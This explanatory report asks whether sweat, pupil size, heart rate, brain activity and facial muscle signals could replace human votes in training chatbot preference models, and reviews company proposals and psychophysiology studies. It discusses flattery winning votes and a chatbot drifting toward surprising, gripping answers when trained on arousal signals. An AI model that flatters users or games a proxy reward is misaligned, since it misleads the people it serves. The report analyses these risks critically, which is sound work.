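# Whether bodily signals such as stress and focus show what a person thinks of an AI's output

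## What is claimed, and what would show it to be true

Developers of chatbots and image generators tune their systems partly on human opinion. They show people two outputs, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a preference model (often called a reward model), a second AI model that predicts which output a person would pick. They then use its predictions as scores when training the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

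Some researchers and companies want to infer people's opinions of AI output from bodily signals. A person reads an answer while sensors record their sweat, pulse, pupils, facial muscles or brain activity, and the recording replaces or supplements their vote on the answer. A preference model built on such recordings is a biometric preference model. Whether one can work depends on how much can be inferred about a person's thoughts from their bodily reactions, which is an older problem in psychology. Someone whose pulse quickens while reading a chatbot's answer may find it wrong, exciting or hard to follow, or may be reacting to something unrelated, such as having just climbed the stairs.

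### How a preference model learns

Most preference models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The model gives every answer a score. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, the formula turns the two scores into the probability that a person picks A:

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

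The probability that a person picks the higher-scored answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by one point, and 88% when they differ by two. Training starts from largely arbitrary scores. For each pair, the computer uses the current scores to calculate the probability of the choice the person made, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability. (Formally, it minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all pairs.) The lower the probability was, the more the scores change. After training on enough pairs, the model can score answers that no one has voted on.

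The formula works with any labels, whether or not they represent opinions. If an engineer records "B wins" because the reader sweated less over B, the model will learn to predict which answers make people sweat less.

Ordinary labels are expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and a contract of about $500,000 is considered small. The data also becomes less useful as models change, because it works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Each comparison carries little information, and some developers discard part of it. They ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but keep only which answer won for training. Lambert also lists possible biases, including too much weight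 on an answer's opening and raters' preference for length or flattery.

The search for other signals therefore combines two hopes. A bodily signal might take less effort than a vote, since nobody has to press a button. It might also pick up something about the person's reaction that the vote leaves out. A signal could easily do one of these without the other.

### What the sensors record, and what it might mean

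| Signal | What the sensor picks up |
|---|---|
| Skin conductance | How easily the skin carries a small current, which rises with sweating |
| Heart rate | Heartbeats per minute |
| Heart rate variability | How much the time between heartbeats varies; makers of wearables often treat it as an index of stress |
| Pupil diameter | The width of the pupil, which changes with light as well as with effort and excitement |
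| Electromyography (EMG) | The electrical activity of muscles, for example those that pull the brows into a frown |
| Breathing | Its rate, depth and regularity |
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest, and for how long |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | The brain's electrical activity, through electrodes on the scalp |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface, through light shone into the head |

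Sweating, heart rate and pupil size are autonomic signals, meaning the involuntary nervous system controls them. They are appealing largely because few people can fake a sweat response on purpose. But a genuine reaction can still have little to do with what the person thinks of the AI's output.

Four quantities are easy to confuse. Arousal is how activated a person is, from calm to excited, whether or not the feeling is pleasant. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Approval is the person's judgment that an output is good, which they state or show through their choices. Output quality is how good the output is by a standard independent of the person's reaction, such as correctness or usefulness.

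Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he owes $4,000 more in tax than he thought. His arousal rises and the feeling is unpleasant, but he may still approve of the answer because it is clear and he would rather know. Neither his pulse nor his approval shows whether the sum is right. If the chatbot had warmly but wrongly told him that he owed nothing, he would have felt better and approved just as much, but ended up worse off. A signal that follows only arousal would rate either answer correctly only by luck. A biometric preference model needs a signal that follows approval, and if the aim is a better chatbot, approval must also follow quality.

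### Who proposes it

The most developed proposal uses only brain signals. It comes from Zander Labs, a company that builds passive brain-computer interfaces, which estimate a person's mental state from ongoing brain activity while the person does nothing to operate them. *Passive BCIs for Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the company's website, proposes using these estimates as the reward in RLHF and calls the method Neuroadaptive Feedback Learning. The post claims four advantages. Evaluators would not have to take any extra action. Feedback would arrive continuously, so a single word or phrase could be rated separately, whereas raters now rate the whole output. The recording would capture the judgements people make on the way to a verdict as well as the verdict. It could also carry several mental states at once, such as mental effort, as a sign that a phrase is hard to understand, and surprise,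 as a sign that it is unexpected.

These claims are about what the method could do with language models, but the evidence in the post comes from an experiment with a cursor. Brain responses to wrong moves steered the cursor to a predetermined target and cut the average number of moves from 27 to 13, where a perfect run takes 10. Each move takes the cursor towards the target or away from it, but an essay or advice on a quarrel with a sister has no such target. The company's ambitions still go well beyond the cursor. In a podcast interview that accompanies Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here's how*, its co-founder Thorsten Zander calls the work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. According to slides by Gehrke (2026), the company plans to launch an EEG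 patch, a small amplifier and software in the second quarter of 2026, which customers could use to train AI systems.

Egra, a New York startup, wants to use a wider range of signals. Its job advert *AI Researcher / Engineer / Intern* lists biosignals, eye-tracking, pupil measurements and video of faces, together with the content people are reacting to and what they do afterwards. The company calls the signal on which developers train AI today "a shadow of what matters". In another advert, *Research Engineer*, a co-founder writes that Egra has raised $5.5 million to build foundation models for brain signals, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. An investor, F4 Fund, makes the clearest link to preference models, describing Egra as using involuntary biosignals to create reward signals for AI models. These are all statements of intent from a recruiter or a backer, and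 none comes with a result. The first advert also says that Egra does not want applicants whose main selling point is a background in neuroscience, because it would rather let a model discover the structure in the data. That may be good engineering, but someone would still have to work out what the patterns the model finds represent.

*Physiological Feedback for Predictive Models* (2024), a patent application that Microsoft filed in March 2023, proposes a method that uses both brain and body signals, and includes an experiment. An eye tracker first establishes when the user looks at a prediction, such as a suggested next word. The system then checks the user's reaction over roughly the next second for a sign that they noticed an error. For example, if someone wants to type "daughter" and sees "dog", their reaction gives such a sign, and the software offers another word. Without the eye tracker,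 the system could mistake a reaction to something else, such as a noise outside, for a reaction to the text.

To test the idea, researchers recorded EEG and pupil size while ten people typed set sentences and a mock system suggested words, about half of them correct. After wrong words, the EEG showed a pattern resembling an error-related potential, the brief change in brain activity that follows when a person notices an error. Before the next keypress, pupils tended to widen more for wrong words than for right ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The application mentions heart rate, heart rate variability and perspiration only as other signals that could be used. Four of the six inventors also co-wrote a conference paper, Mehdizadeh, Cutrell and colleagues (2023), *EEG and Eye-Tracking Error-Related Responses During Predictive Text Interactions*. A follow-on application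 by Wang, Djuric and colleagues (2026), also titled *Physiological Feedback for Predictive Models*, extends the claims to generative text models whose training data includes people's physiological reactions. A patent application seeks legal rights to an invention, so it is not evidence that Microsoft has built such a model.

The idea is older than these companies' plans for it. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, a forum post that draws mostly on conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, argues that brain recordings could supply more and better data about people than their typed words. One use would be a richer approval signal than yes or no. Someone would first have to "ground" the recordings by training a model to decode sentiments from them, and it is an open question whether the result would beat asking people for a rating from 1 to 10.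 The post names pupil dilation, heart rate and skin conductance as alternatives to brain signals, and reports that the safety researchers its author had spoken to knew of no work that used them. Working with language alone was cheaper and looked more promising.

### From the reaction back to the judgement

In a typical laboratory study, researchers put people in a known state and measure their bodies' responses. They might show people errors and find that skin conductance rises. A biometric preference model has to infer the reverse, that a rise in skin conductance means the person saw an error. The laboratory result does not justify that inference.

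In a 1990 article in *American Psychologist*, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary set out when a bodily signal can be used to infer a mental state. It depends on whether other states also produce the signal (specificity) and whether the link holds across situations (generality). They called a signal an "outcome" if many states can produce it and it is tied to one kind of situation. Most experimental findings start as outcomes. A "concomitant" accompanies a state in every situation, but accompanies other states too. A "marker" is specific to one state within a given situation, and an "invariant" is specific to one state in every situation. A company that wanted to sense approval through a wristband all day, whatever the wearer was doing, would need something close to an invariant, but a marker would be enough for a company that seated paid raters in a quiet room.

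A bodily signal can reflect an AI's errors in only a narrow situation, as Microsoft's pupil data show. Typists' pupils widened slightly for wrong words in runs where they relied on the suggestions. In runs where they were told to ignore every suggestion and type the word themselves, their pupils differed very little between wrong and right words before the keypress. The words were equally wrong in both cases, but the errors got in the typists' way only when they relied on the suggestions.

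The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack gave the backward step its usual name, reverse inference, in a 2006 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. His subject was the habit of seeing a brain region light up in a scanner and concluding that the person must be engaged in whatever mental process had lit up that region in earlier studies. Poldrack put the matter in terms of Bayes' rule:

P(state given signal) = P(signal given state) × P(state) / P(signal)

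If many things can set off a signal, observing it is weak evidence of any particular state, even if that state reliably produces it. For example, textbooks associate a brain region called Broca's area with language. Using a database of published scans, Poldrack found that activity there would raise the probability that a task involved language from 50% to about 69%, which is much weaker evidence than the textbook association suggests.

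Applying the same rule to a chatbot shows that stress can be a poor sign of a bad answer even when it is more common after bad answers. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that people judge 20% of a chatbot's answers bad, and that a stress response follows 60% of the bad answers and 30% of the good ones. An experimenter would correctly report that bad answers double the rate of stress. But out of 1,000 answers, stress would follow 120 of the 200 bad ones and 240 of the 800 good ones, so only a third of the stress responses would follow a bad answer. A system that labeled an answer bad whenever stress followed it, and good otherwise, would classify 68% of the answers correctly, compared with 80% for a system that called every answer good.

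Defenders of bodily feedback can point out that preference models learn from pairs of answers, and that stress is more informative in some pairs than it is for single answers. On the same numbers, when one answer is good and the other bad, and only one sets off stress, it is the bad one 78% of the time. But nobody knows in advance which pairs contain a good and a bad answer. Among randomly drawn pairs in which exactly one answer sets off stress, the person judges both answers good or both bad about 62% of the time. The label then records a difference that exists only in the stress response.

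### Weak signals and biased ones

Stress that is simply present or absent is a crude case. More often a signal and a judgement both vary by degrees, and researchers report the correlation between them, a number r that runs from 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one), leaving negative values aside. Correlations are hard to picture. A second illustration turns them into something that a preference model can use. If signal and judgement are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and relate to each other along a straight line, then the probability that the signal puts two randomly chosen outputs in the same order as the person's judgement is

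1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With a correlation of 0.2, the signal would order 56% of pairs correctly. With a correlation of 0.5, which many psychologists would regard as large, it would order 67% correctly. To reach 90%, it would need a correlation of 0.95.

A rate of 56%, though only slightly better than chance, can still be useful, because preference models learn from many comparisons and averaging reduces random error. Suppose 25 people react to the same outputs, their true judgements agree, and other influences on their bodies are independent between people. Averaging their reactions would then raise the rate from 56% to 75%, and with enough people it would approach 100%. This is the best argument for collecting bodily signals in bulk, and for choosing cheap sensors over good ones. The argument is weaker for a device that adapts to a single wearer, who reads each answer once and so provides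 only one reaction to it.

Averaging does not remove an error that all readers share. Suppose surprise also affects every reader's signal equally, with 1.5 times the weight of judgement, and surprising answers are on average no better or worse than others. Under the same assumptions, the averaged signal then never exceeds 69%, whether there are 25 readers or 25 million. Training on this signal makes the problem worse, because if a chatbot's developers can make its answers more surprising as easily as they can make them better, the score will rise more from the added surprise.

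Feedback that people give unintentionally is prone to such errors even when no sensor is involved. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that implicit feedback contains no definite negatives. A user who shows no sign of liking an answer may dislike it or may not have read it, so a reward model that treats every missing sign as a rejection will be consistently biased. A flat skin-conductance trace is ambiguous in the same way.

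How strongly a bodily signal correlates with a reader's opinion matters less than what else affects the signal. Noise from fidgeting and loose electrodes can be averaged out by adding more readers, which costs money. A consistent bias towards whatever is loud, novel or alarming would remain after averaging and change what the model learns.

### New people, and what the text already gives away

Resting pulse varies from person to person, and some people hardly sweat. A classifier trained on a person's recordings can exploit that person's quirks, so it will score better on them than on a stranger. A fair test therefore keeps some people out of the training data. It should keep some outputs out as well, because otherwise the model can memorise which outputs people liked and make its predictions without using the sensor data.

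Calibrating a model to each new person can improve it considerably. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) used fNIRS recordings to judge how well an AI agent was performing. Fine-tuning on a small sample of data from each new person raised the models' F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 17% for models that distinguished two categories and 41% for those that distinguished more. But calibration needs labelled examples from the new person, and if those labels are ratings, the person still has to do some of the rating that the sensors were meant to replace.

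Even a signal that works on strangers may be redundant. Incremental validity is how much a signal improves prediction beyond what is already known. For a biometric preference model, the alternatives are a model that reads the output's text and simply asking the person. Results compared with text-based models are mixed so far. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding mouse and gaze data raised a text-based reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* recorded brain activity while 21 people compared answers about images, and an exploratory combination of EEG with existing reward models did not yet beat the reward models alone. Microsoft's inventors suggest a version of this test for choosing sensors, in which a classifier is trained with each signal in turn and only the signals that improve its accuracy are kept.

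The second rival, simply asking the person, is harder to beat. If the goal is to predict what someone would say about an answer, asking them gives the result directly, so a sensor can only be better by being cheaper or more convenient. Anyone who claims that bodily signals offer something richer has to name a different target, such as whether the person returns to the answer a week later, whether they regret following it, or whether it was correct. The signals must then predict that target better than the person's own rating does. Zander Labs and Egra both make this claim, but in the blog post and the job adverts they name no target that anyone could check it against.

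### What ordinary votes can and cannot predict

HUMAINE, a project that uses no sensors, provides a useful yardstick. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, runs the project, in which members of the public in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous AI models and say which they prefer. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova (2026) reports that people declared a tie on trust and safety in 65% of comparisons, against 10% when they had to name an overall winner. People usually had a clear overall preference but were less decided about specific qualities. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, the run that ended in June 2026 covers 51 AI models, 23,707 people and 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

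Prolific tried to predict those votes from the conversations, using length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality scores from a language model. Accuracy levelled off at about 66%. Having a language model read both conversations side by side changed accuracy by about one point, even when the model also had the rater's past reasoning. Holding some raters out of training did not change accuracy.

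The 66% figure is how often one set of methods, working from the conversation, correctly guesses a given rater's pick. It does not establish a limit on what anyone can know about a person's preference, or a mark that a bodily signal must reach. The other 34% of picks may reflect stable preferences that the text doesn't reveal, in which case a sensor on the rater could in principle recover some of them. Or they may reflect whims that would change by the next day, leaving little to recover. Separating the two requires a study in which the same people judge the same pairs twice, which Prolific has not yet run. Prolific notes that one underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variance in people's ratings, close to the 66%, and suspects that this sets the ceiling. That seems doubtful, because a share of variance and a share of correct guesses are different quantities, and one does not in general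 limit the other.

The project's finding on flattery matters more for bodily signals because it concerns approval itself. Across all votes, an answer that scored one standard deviation higher on flattery than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning. Much of that effect came from differences in strength between the models. With strength held constant, the factor fell to 1.12, which turns an even chance into about 53%. Achieving the user's goal counted for more, with a factor of 1.28, or about 56%. So people mostly reward substance, but they also reward flattery a little, regardless of the answer's quality, and slightly mark down answers whose confidence is well calibrated. A language model assigned these scores, so the exact sizes of the effects deserve some caution. Prolific also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, gave objectively strong answers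 but ranked in the lower half for preference.

Even a sensor that read approval perfectly would have all of these problems. It might do worse than votes if praise produces a stronger bodily response than correct information does, or better if praise affects the bodily signal less than it affects the vote. To find out, researchers would need to show people answers of known correctness, some flattering and some plain, and compare how far flattery shifts the votes with how far it shifts the signal.

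## Skin conductance, heart rate and pupils: responses to emotional pictures

Psychologists have spent decades recording how the involuntary nervous system responds to things people like and dislike, most often photographs. Photographs are an easy case for a sensor because people recognise a kitten or a mutilated body instantly, the feeling is strong, and the experimenter knows beforehand what most people will feel. A chatbot's paragraph on pension rules has none of these advantages. If a signal cannot separate pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones, it is unlikely to show whether a person thinks an answer is good.

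### The standard experiment

Many experimenters take their pictures from the International Affective Picture System, a library that the psychologist Peter Lang and his colleagues developed in 1988. Large groups of people rated each picture for valence (how pleasant it feels) and arousal (how strongly it excites), so experimenters can choose pleasant and unpleasant pictures that are equally arousing. A participant wearing electrodes looks at each picture for about six seconds and, in many studies, then rates the feeling it produced. The next picture usually follows after about ten seconds, because sweat and heart rate take time to settle. The researchers compare the readings during each picture with those just before it.

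In *Looking at pictures*, Lang, Greenwald and colleagues (1993) recorded skin conductance, heart rate and facial muscle activity while people viewed colour pictures. They ranked 21 pictures by each participant's own arousal ratings and looked at how skin conductance changed with rank. Across the whole group, they found a correlation of 0.81 between skin conductance and arousal, which is very high for psychology.

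The correlation of 0.81 describes the group's average response at each rank, and individual responses followed the ranking much less closely. The correlation was positive in 77% of participants but statistically significant (above 0.37) in only 33%. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.81 means that skin conductance puts 80% of pairs of pictures in the right order of arousal, and a correlation of 0.37 means that it gets 62% right. For two-thirds of the participants, it did worse than 62%. Some of the shortfall is due to chance, because 21 pictures is a small sample, but a device that learned from one wearer's reactions would face the same noise.

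Ordering pictures by arousal also doesn't show whether the person liked them. Winton, Putnam and Krauss (1984), in *Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of the Dimensional Structure of Emotion*, showed people 25 slides and found the largest skin conductance responses to the most pleasant and most unpleasant ones. A high reading therefore means that the picture was strong, but it could have been either pleasant or unpleasant.

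### Why sweat and pupils follow arousal

The autonomic nervous system has a sympathetic branch, which readies the body for action, and a parasympathetic branch, which slows it down and conserves energy. Only sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands, so anything that puts a person on alert, whether an erotic photograph or a pointed gun, moistens the skin.

Two muscles control the size of the pupil. Sympathetic nerves activate the dilator, which widens the pupil, and parasympathetic nerves activate the sphincter, which narrows it. The pupil therefore widens when sympathetic activity rises or parasympathetic activity falls.

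In 1960 Eckhard Hess and James Polt reported that pupils widen at pleasant pictures and narrow at unpleasant ones, which would make pupil size a direct measure of liking. Their early work used as few as five people and five pictures, and others had trouble repeating it. *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation* (Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues, 2008) describes a much better test, in which 27 students viewed 96 greyscale pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant sets that were matched for brightness. Pupils first narrowed in response to the light. From about two seconds on, they were wider for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, with no statistically significant difference between pleasant and unpleasant. Skin conductance showed the same pattern. Pictures that produced more sweat also produced wider pupils, which suggests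 that the sympathetic nervous system causes both responses.

Pupils also widen during mental work, but apparently because the parasympathetic branch relaxes the sphincter. A camera records a wider pupil in either case. Light also affects pupil size, and in Bradley and colleagues' data it predicted pupil size far better than skin conductance did. Scrolling from a dark image to a white page of text would change a reader's pupils whatever they thought of the text.

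### Two branches, one heart

Heart rate is harder to interpret because both branches of the autonomic nervous system affect it. Sympathetic activity speeds the heart up over several seconds, and parasympathetic activity slows it within a fraction of a second. *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence*, a 2025 review, points out that either branch can be active independently, so a researcher cannot infer the state of one from the other. An unchanged pulse might mean that neither branch has responded, or that both have and their effects cancel out.

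Heart rate was the only autonomic signal in Bradley and colleagues' experiment that distinguished unpleasant pictures from pleasant ones. Hearts slow for a few seconds when people attend to something. In the experiment, heart rate fell by 1.76 beats per minute for unpleasant pictures, 0.87 for pleasant ones and 0.81 for neutral ones. A sensor would have to detect a difference of about one beat per minute to distinguish unpleasant pictures from the others, and it still would not distinguish pleasant pictures from neutral ones.

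Whether emotion speeds up or slows the heart depends on what the person is doing. Brouwer, van Wouwe and colleagues (2013), in *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, note that people's hearts tend to beat faster when they recall emotional memories, whether pleasant or unpleasant. They also cite the psychologist Sylvia Kreibig's proposal that passive emotions, such as quiet sadness and contentment, tend to slow the heart, while active ones, such as anger and joy, tend to speed it up. On that account, if a wrong answer disappointed one reader and infuriated another, the first reader's heart would tend to slow and the second's to speed up, even though they agreed about the answer.

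### How closely the signals follow reported feeling

The comparisons so far mostly group pictures by other people's ratings. For a biometric preference model to work, the signal must follow the wearer's own feelings from one item to the next. *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* (Cuve, Harper and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 51 people and 56 pictures. After each picture, participants rated how negative or positive, and how calm or agitated, it had made them feel.

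Pupils widened with felt arousal and, on average, did not respond to valence. Skin conductance rose with arousal and with unpleasantness when the researchers tested each rating alone, but neither rating predicted it when both were in the same model. The unpleasant pictures in this set also tended to feel more intense, so the two ratings largely overlapped, and someone who tested only valence might conclude that sweat is a sign of displeasure. Heart rate slowed more for more negative pictures, even when arousal was in the model.

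All these relationships were modest and varied greatly between people. On average, the link between pupil size and arousal was stronger when people felt positive, though some participants showed the reverse. The link between skin conductance and arousal was stronger when people felt negative. On individual trials, pupil size and skin conductance did not predict each other, although both are supposed to measure arousal and Bradley and colleagues had found that they rose and fell together. Averaging probably explains much of the difference, because Bradley and colleagues combined all their participants' responses before comparing pictures.

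Cuve and colleagues then found two common dimensions, the main ways in which ratings and bodily signals vary together. The first accounted for 29% of the variation and combined reported feelings with all three signals. The second accounted for 25% and consisted almost entirely of bodily signals, with ratings contributing less than 1%. The researchers suggest that the second dimension reflects the orienting response, the body's reaction to anything new or significant. If so, a model trained on these signals would partly learn what catches people's attention, and averaging over more readers would not remove that bias.

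The ratings could be at fault if the body registers feelings that people fail to report. Experiments in which people deliberately change their feelings help to test this. Participants look at something upsetting and either reappraise it, for instance by taking a detached view, or suppress their reaction. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) combined 78 such studies in 23 meta-analyses and found that the effects on autonomic measures were small on average and highly inconsistent across studies. In some earlier experiments, suppression raised sympathetic activity while reported feeling stayed the same. The rise may reflect hidden emotion, but researchers have also attributed it to the effort of hiding a reaction. A rater who politely conceals her irritation might sweat more because of that effort.

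### Separating pleasantness from intensity

When unpleasant pictures are also the more intense ones, an experiment cannot establish whether the body responds to unpleasantness or to intensity. Two studies avoided this problem by varying them separately. They showed blocks of pictures that were pleasant and exciting, pleasant and calm, unpleasant and exciting, or unpleasant and calm, and measured the body's response over a whole block. Brouwer and colleagues had 11 participants and also used sounds. *Modulation of individual and synchronized activities of ankle plantarflexors during quiet standing* (Takahashi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) was mainly about how emotion affects balance, so participants stood on a force plate. It analysed data from 21 men.

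| Signal | Brouwer and colleagues (11 people, seated) | Takahashi and colleagues (21 men, standing) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Higher with arousal; no effect of valence | Higher with arousal; no effect of valence |
| Heart rate | Lower with arousal; higher for pleasant material | Lower with arousal for unpleasant pictures; no overall effect of valence |
| Heart rate variability | Higher with arousal; no effect of valence | Higher for unpleasant pictures; no effect of arousal |

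The two studies agree on skin conductance but contradict each other on heart rate variability, though both calculated it in nearly the same way. Brouwer and colleagues, who had proposed it as a possible indicator of arousal, found that it followed arousal, while Takahashi and colleagues, who had adopted it as an indicator of valence, found that it followed valence. Both effects were only just statistically significant, and the samples were small, so either could be due to chance. Breathing could also be involved, because slow, deep breaths sharply increase heart rate variability, and Brouwer and colleagues suggest that people may have taken a few during the exciting blocks. Their result also conflicts with research on stress and fear, in which more arousal goes with less variability.

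The agreement on skin conductance is good evidence that it follows intensity. Brouwer and colleagues found a difference in sweat between the exciting and calmer blocks, although participants' ratings of the two mostly did not differ. A proponent of sensors could fairly argue that the body was more sensitive than the questionnaire here, but participants gave those ratings at the end, on seeing the material again.

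Skin conductance and heart rate variability are too slow to show which phrase in a text a reader reacted to. Cuve and colleagues counted a skin response if it occurred between one and six seconds after a picture appeared. Someone who reads four words a second reads about twenty words in those five seconds. Heart rate variability needs at least a minute of recording, in which the same person would read 240 words, more than many chatbot answers contain.

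### Whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern

Defenders of bodily measures can reply that valence and arousal are too coarse. Perhaps anger, pride and relief each have their own combination of sweat, heart rate and breathing, which a computer could recognise by reading all the signals at once. William James held in the nineteenth century that distinct emotions come with distinct bodily changes, and an early objection was that autonomic events are too slow and too undifferentiated for that, as *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate* recounts. Psychologists now call the claim that each emotion has a diagnostic pattern the fingerprint hypothesis. It allows responses to vary from one occasion to the next. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* compares it with real fingerprints, which smudge differently on each surface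 but are still supposed to identify their owner.

Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, reviewed the evidence and argued that different emotions have specific patterns of autonomic activity. In her summary, happiness goes with more sympathetic and less parasympathetic activity, contentment with the opposite, and amusement with more of both. No single sensor could separate all three, but a sensor for each branch might. One reason to expect such patterns is that emotions prepare people for different actions, and running away makes different demands on the heart and blood vessels than resting after a meal does.

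More recent support comes from *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, in which older adults watched short clips meant to produce five emotions. The researchers used software to search recordings of several bodily signals for recurring states, without giving it data on which clip was playing. Some states occurred more often during certain clips. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or the time since the start might explain part of the result.

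By contrast, Zaehringer and colleagues summarise the largest pooled analysis as failing to confirm distinct patterns, with emotions producing an unspecific set of bodily changes. That analysis, *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), combined 202 laboratory studies of healthy adults and used both conventional meta-analysis and pattern classification, which considers combinations of signals. Supporters of distinct patterns can reasonably reply that laboratory emotions are mild, and that real fear might have a clearer pattern than fear of a film. They can also reply that a meta-analysis compares averages from different people in different situations, which could blur patterns that are stable within one person.

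The evidence is even weaker for positive emotions. In *Autonomic nervous system activity during positive emotions*, Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues (2022) pooled 686 effect sizes from 180 studies with 6,546 participants, covering 11 emotions, including amusement, awe, contentment, gratitude and pride. They concluded that positive emotions produce either no increase in autonomic activity or a weak and highly variable one, though they treat this as a well-founded hypothesis that needs more research. Kreibig is the leading advocate of the view that each emotion has its own pattern of autonomic activity, so bias against that view is unlikely to explain the finding. The finding matters for chatbots because competent models mostly produce acceptable answers, so a preference model has to rank one mildly pleasing answer above another.

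### New people and new pictures

Classifiers that combine several signals often identify emotions more accurately than chance. Cuve and colleagues trained one to tell whether a picture was negative, neutral or positive. It was right 50% of the time on test data, compared with 33% for guessing. But it used the two dimensions described above, which were defined partly by participants' own ratings. The almost purely bodily dimension added nothing to its accuracy, which came entirely from the one that mixed ratings with signals. The 50% therefore overstates how well sensors could do without those ratings.

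The choice of material can also raise accuracy. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* explains that experimenters typically select the clips or scenarios that best separate the intended emotions. Suppose the fear clip shows a chase and the sadness clip shows a woman sitting at a window. Heart rate responds to movement on a screen. Zaehringer and colleagues cite experiments in which it returned to normal during a still picture but slowed further when the picture moved. A classifier could tell the two clips apart by the heart's response to movement alone, then fail on a fear clip with no movement.

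If some viewers' pupils follow arousal mainly when they feel good and other viewers' mainly when they feel bad, a rule that works for the first group misleads about the second. Quigley and Barrett (2014), in *Is there consistency and specificity of autonomic changes during emotional episodes?*, reviewed classification studies and earlier meta-analyses and found minimal evidence that autonomic patterns are consistent and specific across studies. A commercial system would have to pass a similar test, since a new study usually changes both the people and the material. A classifier could still work for the people and pictures it learned from.

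Lisa Feldman Barrett, a co-author of that review and of Siegel and colleagues' analysis, argues in *Variation is the norm*, an endnote to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, that the same emotion involves different bodily responses on different occasions, and that this variation depends on context rather than being noise. If she is right, a system could still learn how one person's body responds in one setting, such as when a rater sits at a desk reading answers of similar length. It would have to learn again for the next person, and perhaps for the same person on a different task.

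### From a feeling to a verdict

Even a perfect reading of someone's feelings would not establish what they think of an AI's answer. Cuve and colleagues asked, "How did you feel watching the image?", not whether it was a good photograph. A picture editor might feel sick at an image of a war victim and still put it on the front page, or find a photograph of a sunset pleasant but worthless.

The choice of scale matters far more to a developer than to someone who wants to know what pictures make people feel, because each step from signal to verdict loses information. As an invented example, if a signal correlates at 0.3 with pleasantness, pleasantness correlates at 0.5 with approval, and the signal has no other connection with approval, then the signal correlates with approval at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Under the bell-curve assumptions, ranking answers by that signal would match the person's preference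 in 55% of pairs.

Comparing two answers to the same question should help somewhat. *Effects of Picture Content and Intensity on Affective Physiological Response* reports that skin conductance depends on what a picture depicts as well as how intense it is, and two answers about the same illness would share most of the influence of subject matter. The remaining difference would reflect tone and vividness as well as quality. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, people found the more arousing pictures more interesting and chose to look at them for longer, and skin conductance belonged to the same cluster of measures. A chatbot that learned to raise skin conductance might therefore become more gripping, whether the news was good or bad, without becoming more accurate.

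## Muscle tension: frowns, smiles and effort

Unlike sweat glands, some facial muscles respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant things. When Lang and colleagues showed people pictures, skin conductance rose with arousal, while activity in two facial muscles varied with how pleasant they judged the pictures to be.

### What electrodes on the face record

The corrugator supercilii lies above the inner end of each eyebrow and pulls the brows down and together into a frown. The zygomaticus major runs from the cheekbone to the corner of the mouth and pulls it up into a smile. Muscle fibres give off small electrical pulses as they contract. In electromyography (EMG), a pair of electrodes on the skin over a muscle records the voltage between them, often a thousand times a second. Software filters out interference, turns negative values positive and smooths the result into a curve, which rises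 as the muscle works harder. *Unobservable Facial Actions and Emotion*, a review of the first two decades of facial EMG research on emotion, describes the method as sensitive to facial actions too slight to see. This sensitivity matters for studying reactions to AI output, because few people visibly frown at text.

Jeff Larsen, Catherine Norris and John Cacioppo compared the frowning and smiling muscles in a 2003 article in *Psychophysiology*. They recorded both muscles in 68 women who looked at pictures, listened to sounds and read words, and who reported how positive and how negative each one made them feel. Pleasantness had a stronger linear effect on the frowning muscle, which tensed with negative feelings and relaxed with positive ones. The smiling muscle did not show this two-way pattern.

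People pull up their cheeks when they wince as well as when they smile. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* found that the smiling muscle and the muscle around the eye were both more active when people felt either good or bad than when they felt neutral. Activity in the frowning muscle rose steadily as feelings became less pleasant. A raised cheek is therefore ambiguous, like a sweaty palm, but less so, because the level of muscle activity differed between good and bad feelings.

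Facial muscle activity is modestly linked to reported feelings. In *Relationships among Facial Mimicry, Emotional Experience, and Emotion Recognition*, people watched moving facial expressions and reported their own feelings. Reported pleasantness correlated at −0.26 with activity in the frowning muscle and 0.28 with activity in the smiling muscle, while the correlations with arousal were close to zero. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, with a correlation of 0.28, smiling-muscle activity would correctly order only 59% of pairs by pleasantness.

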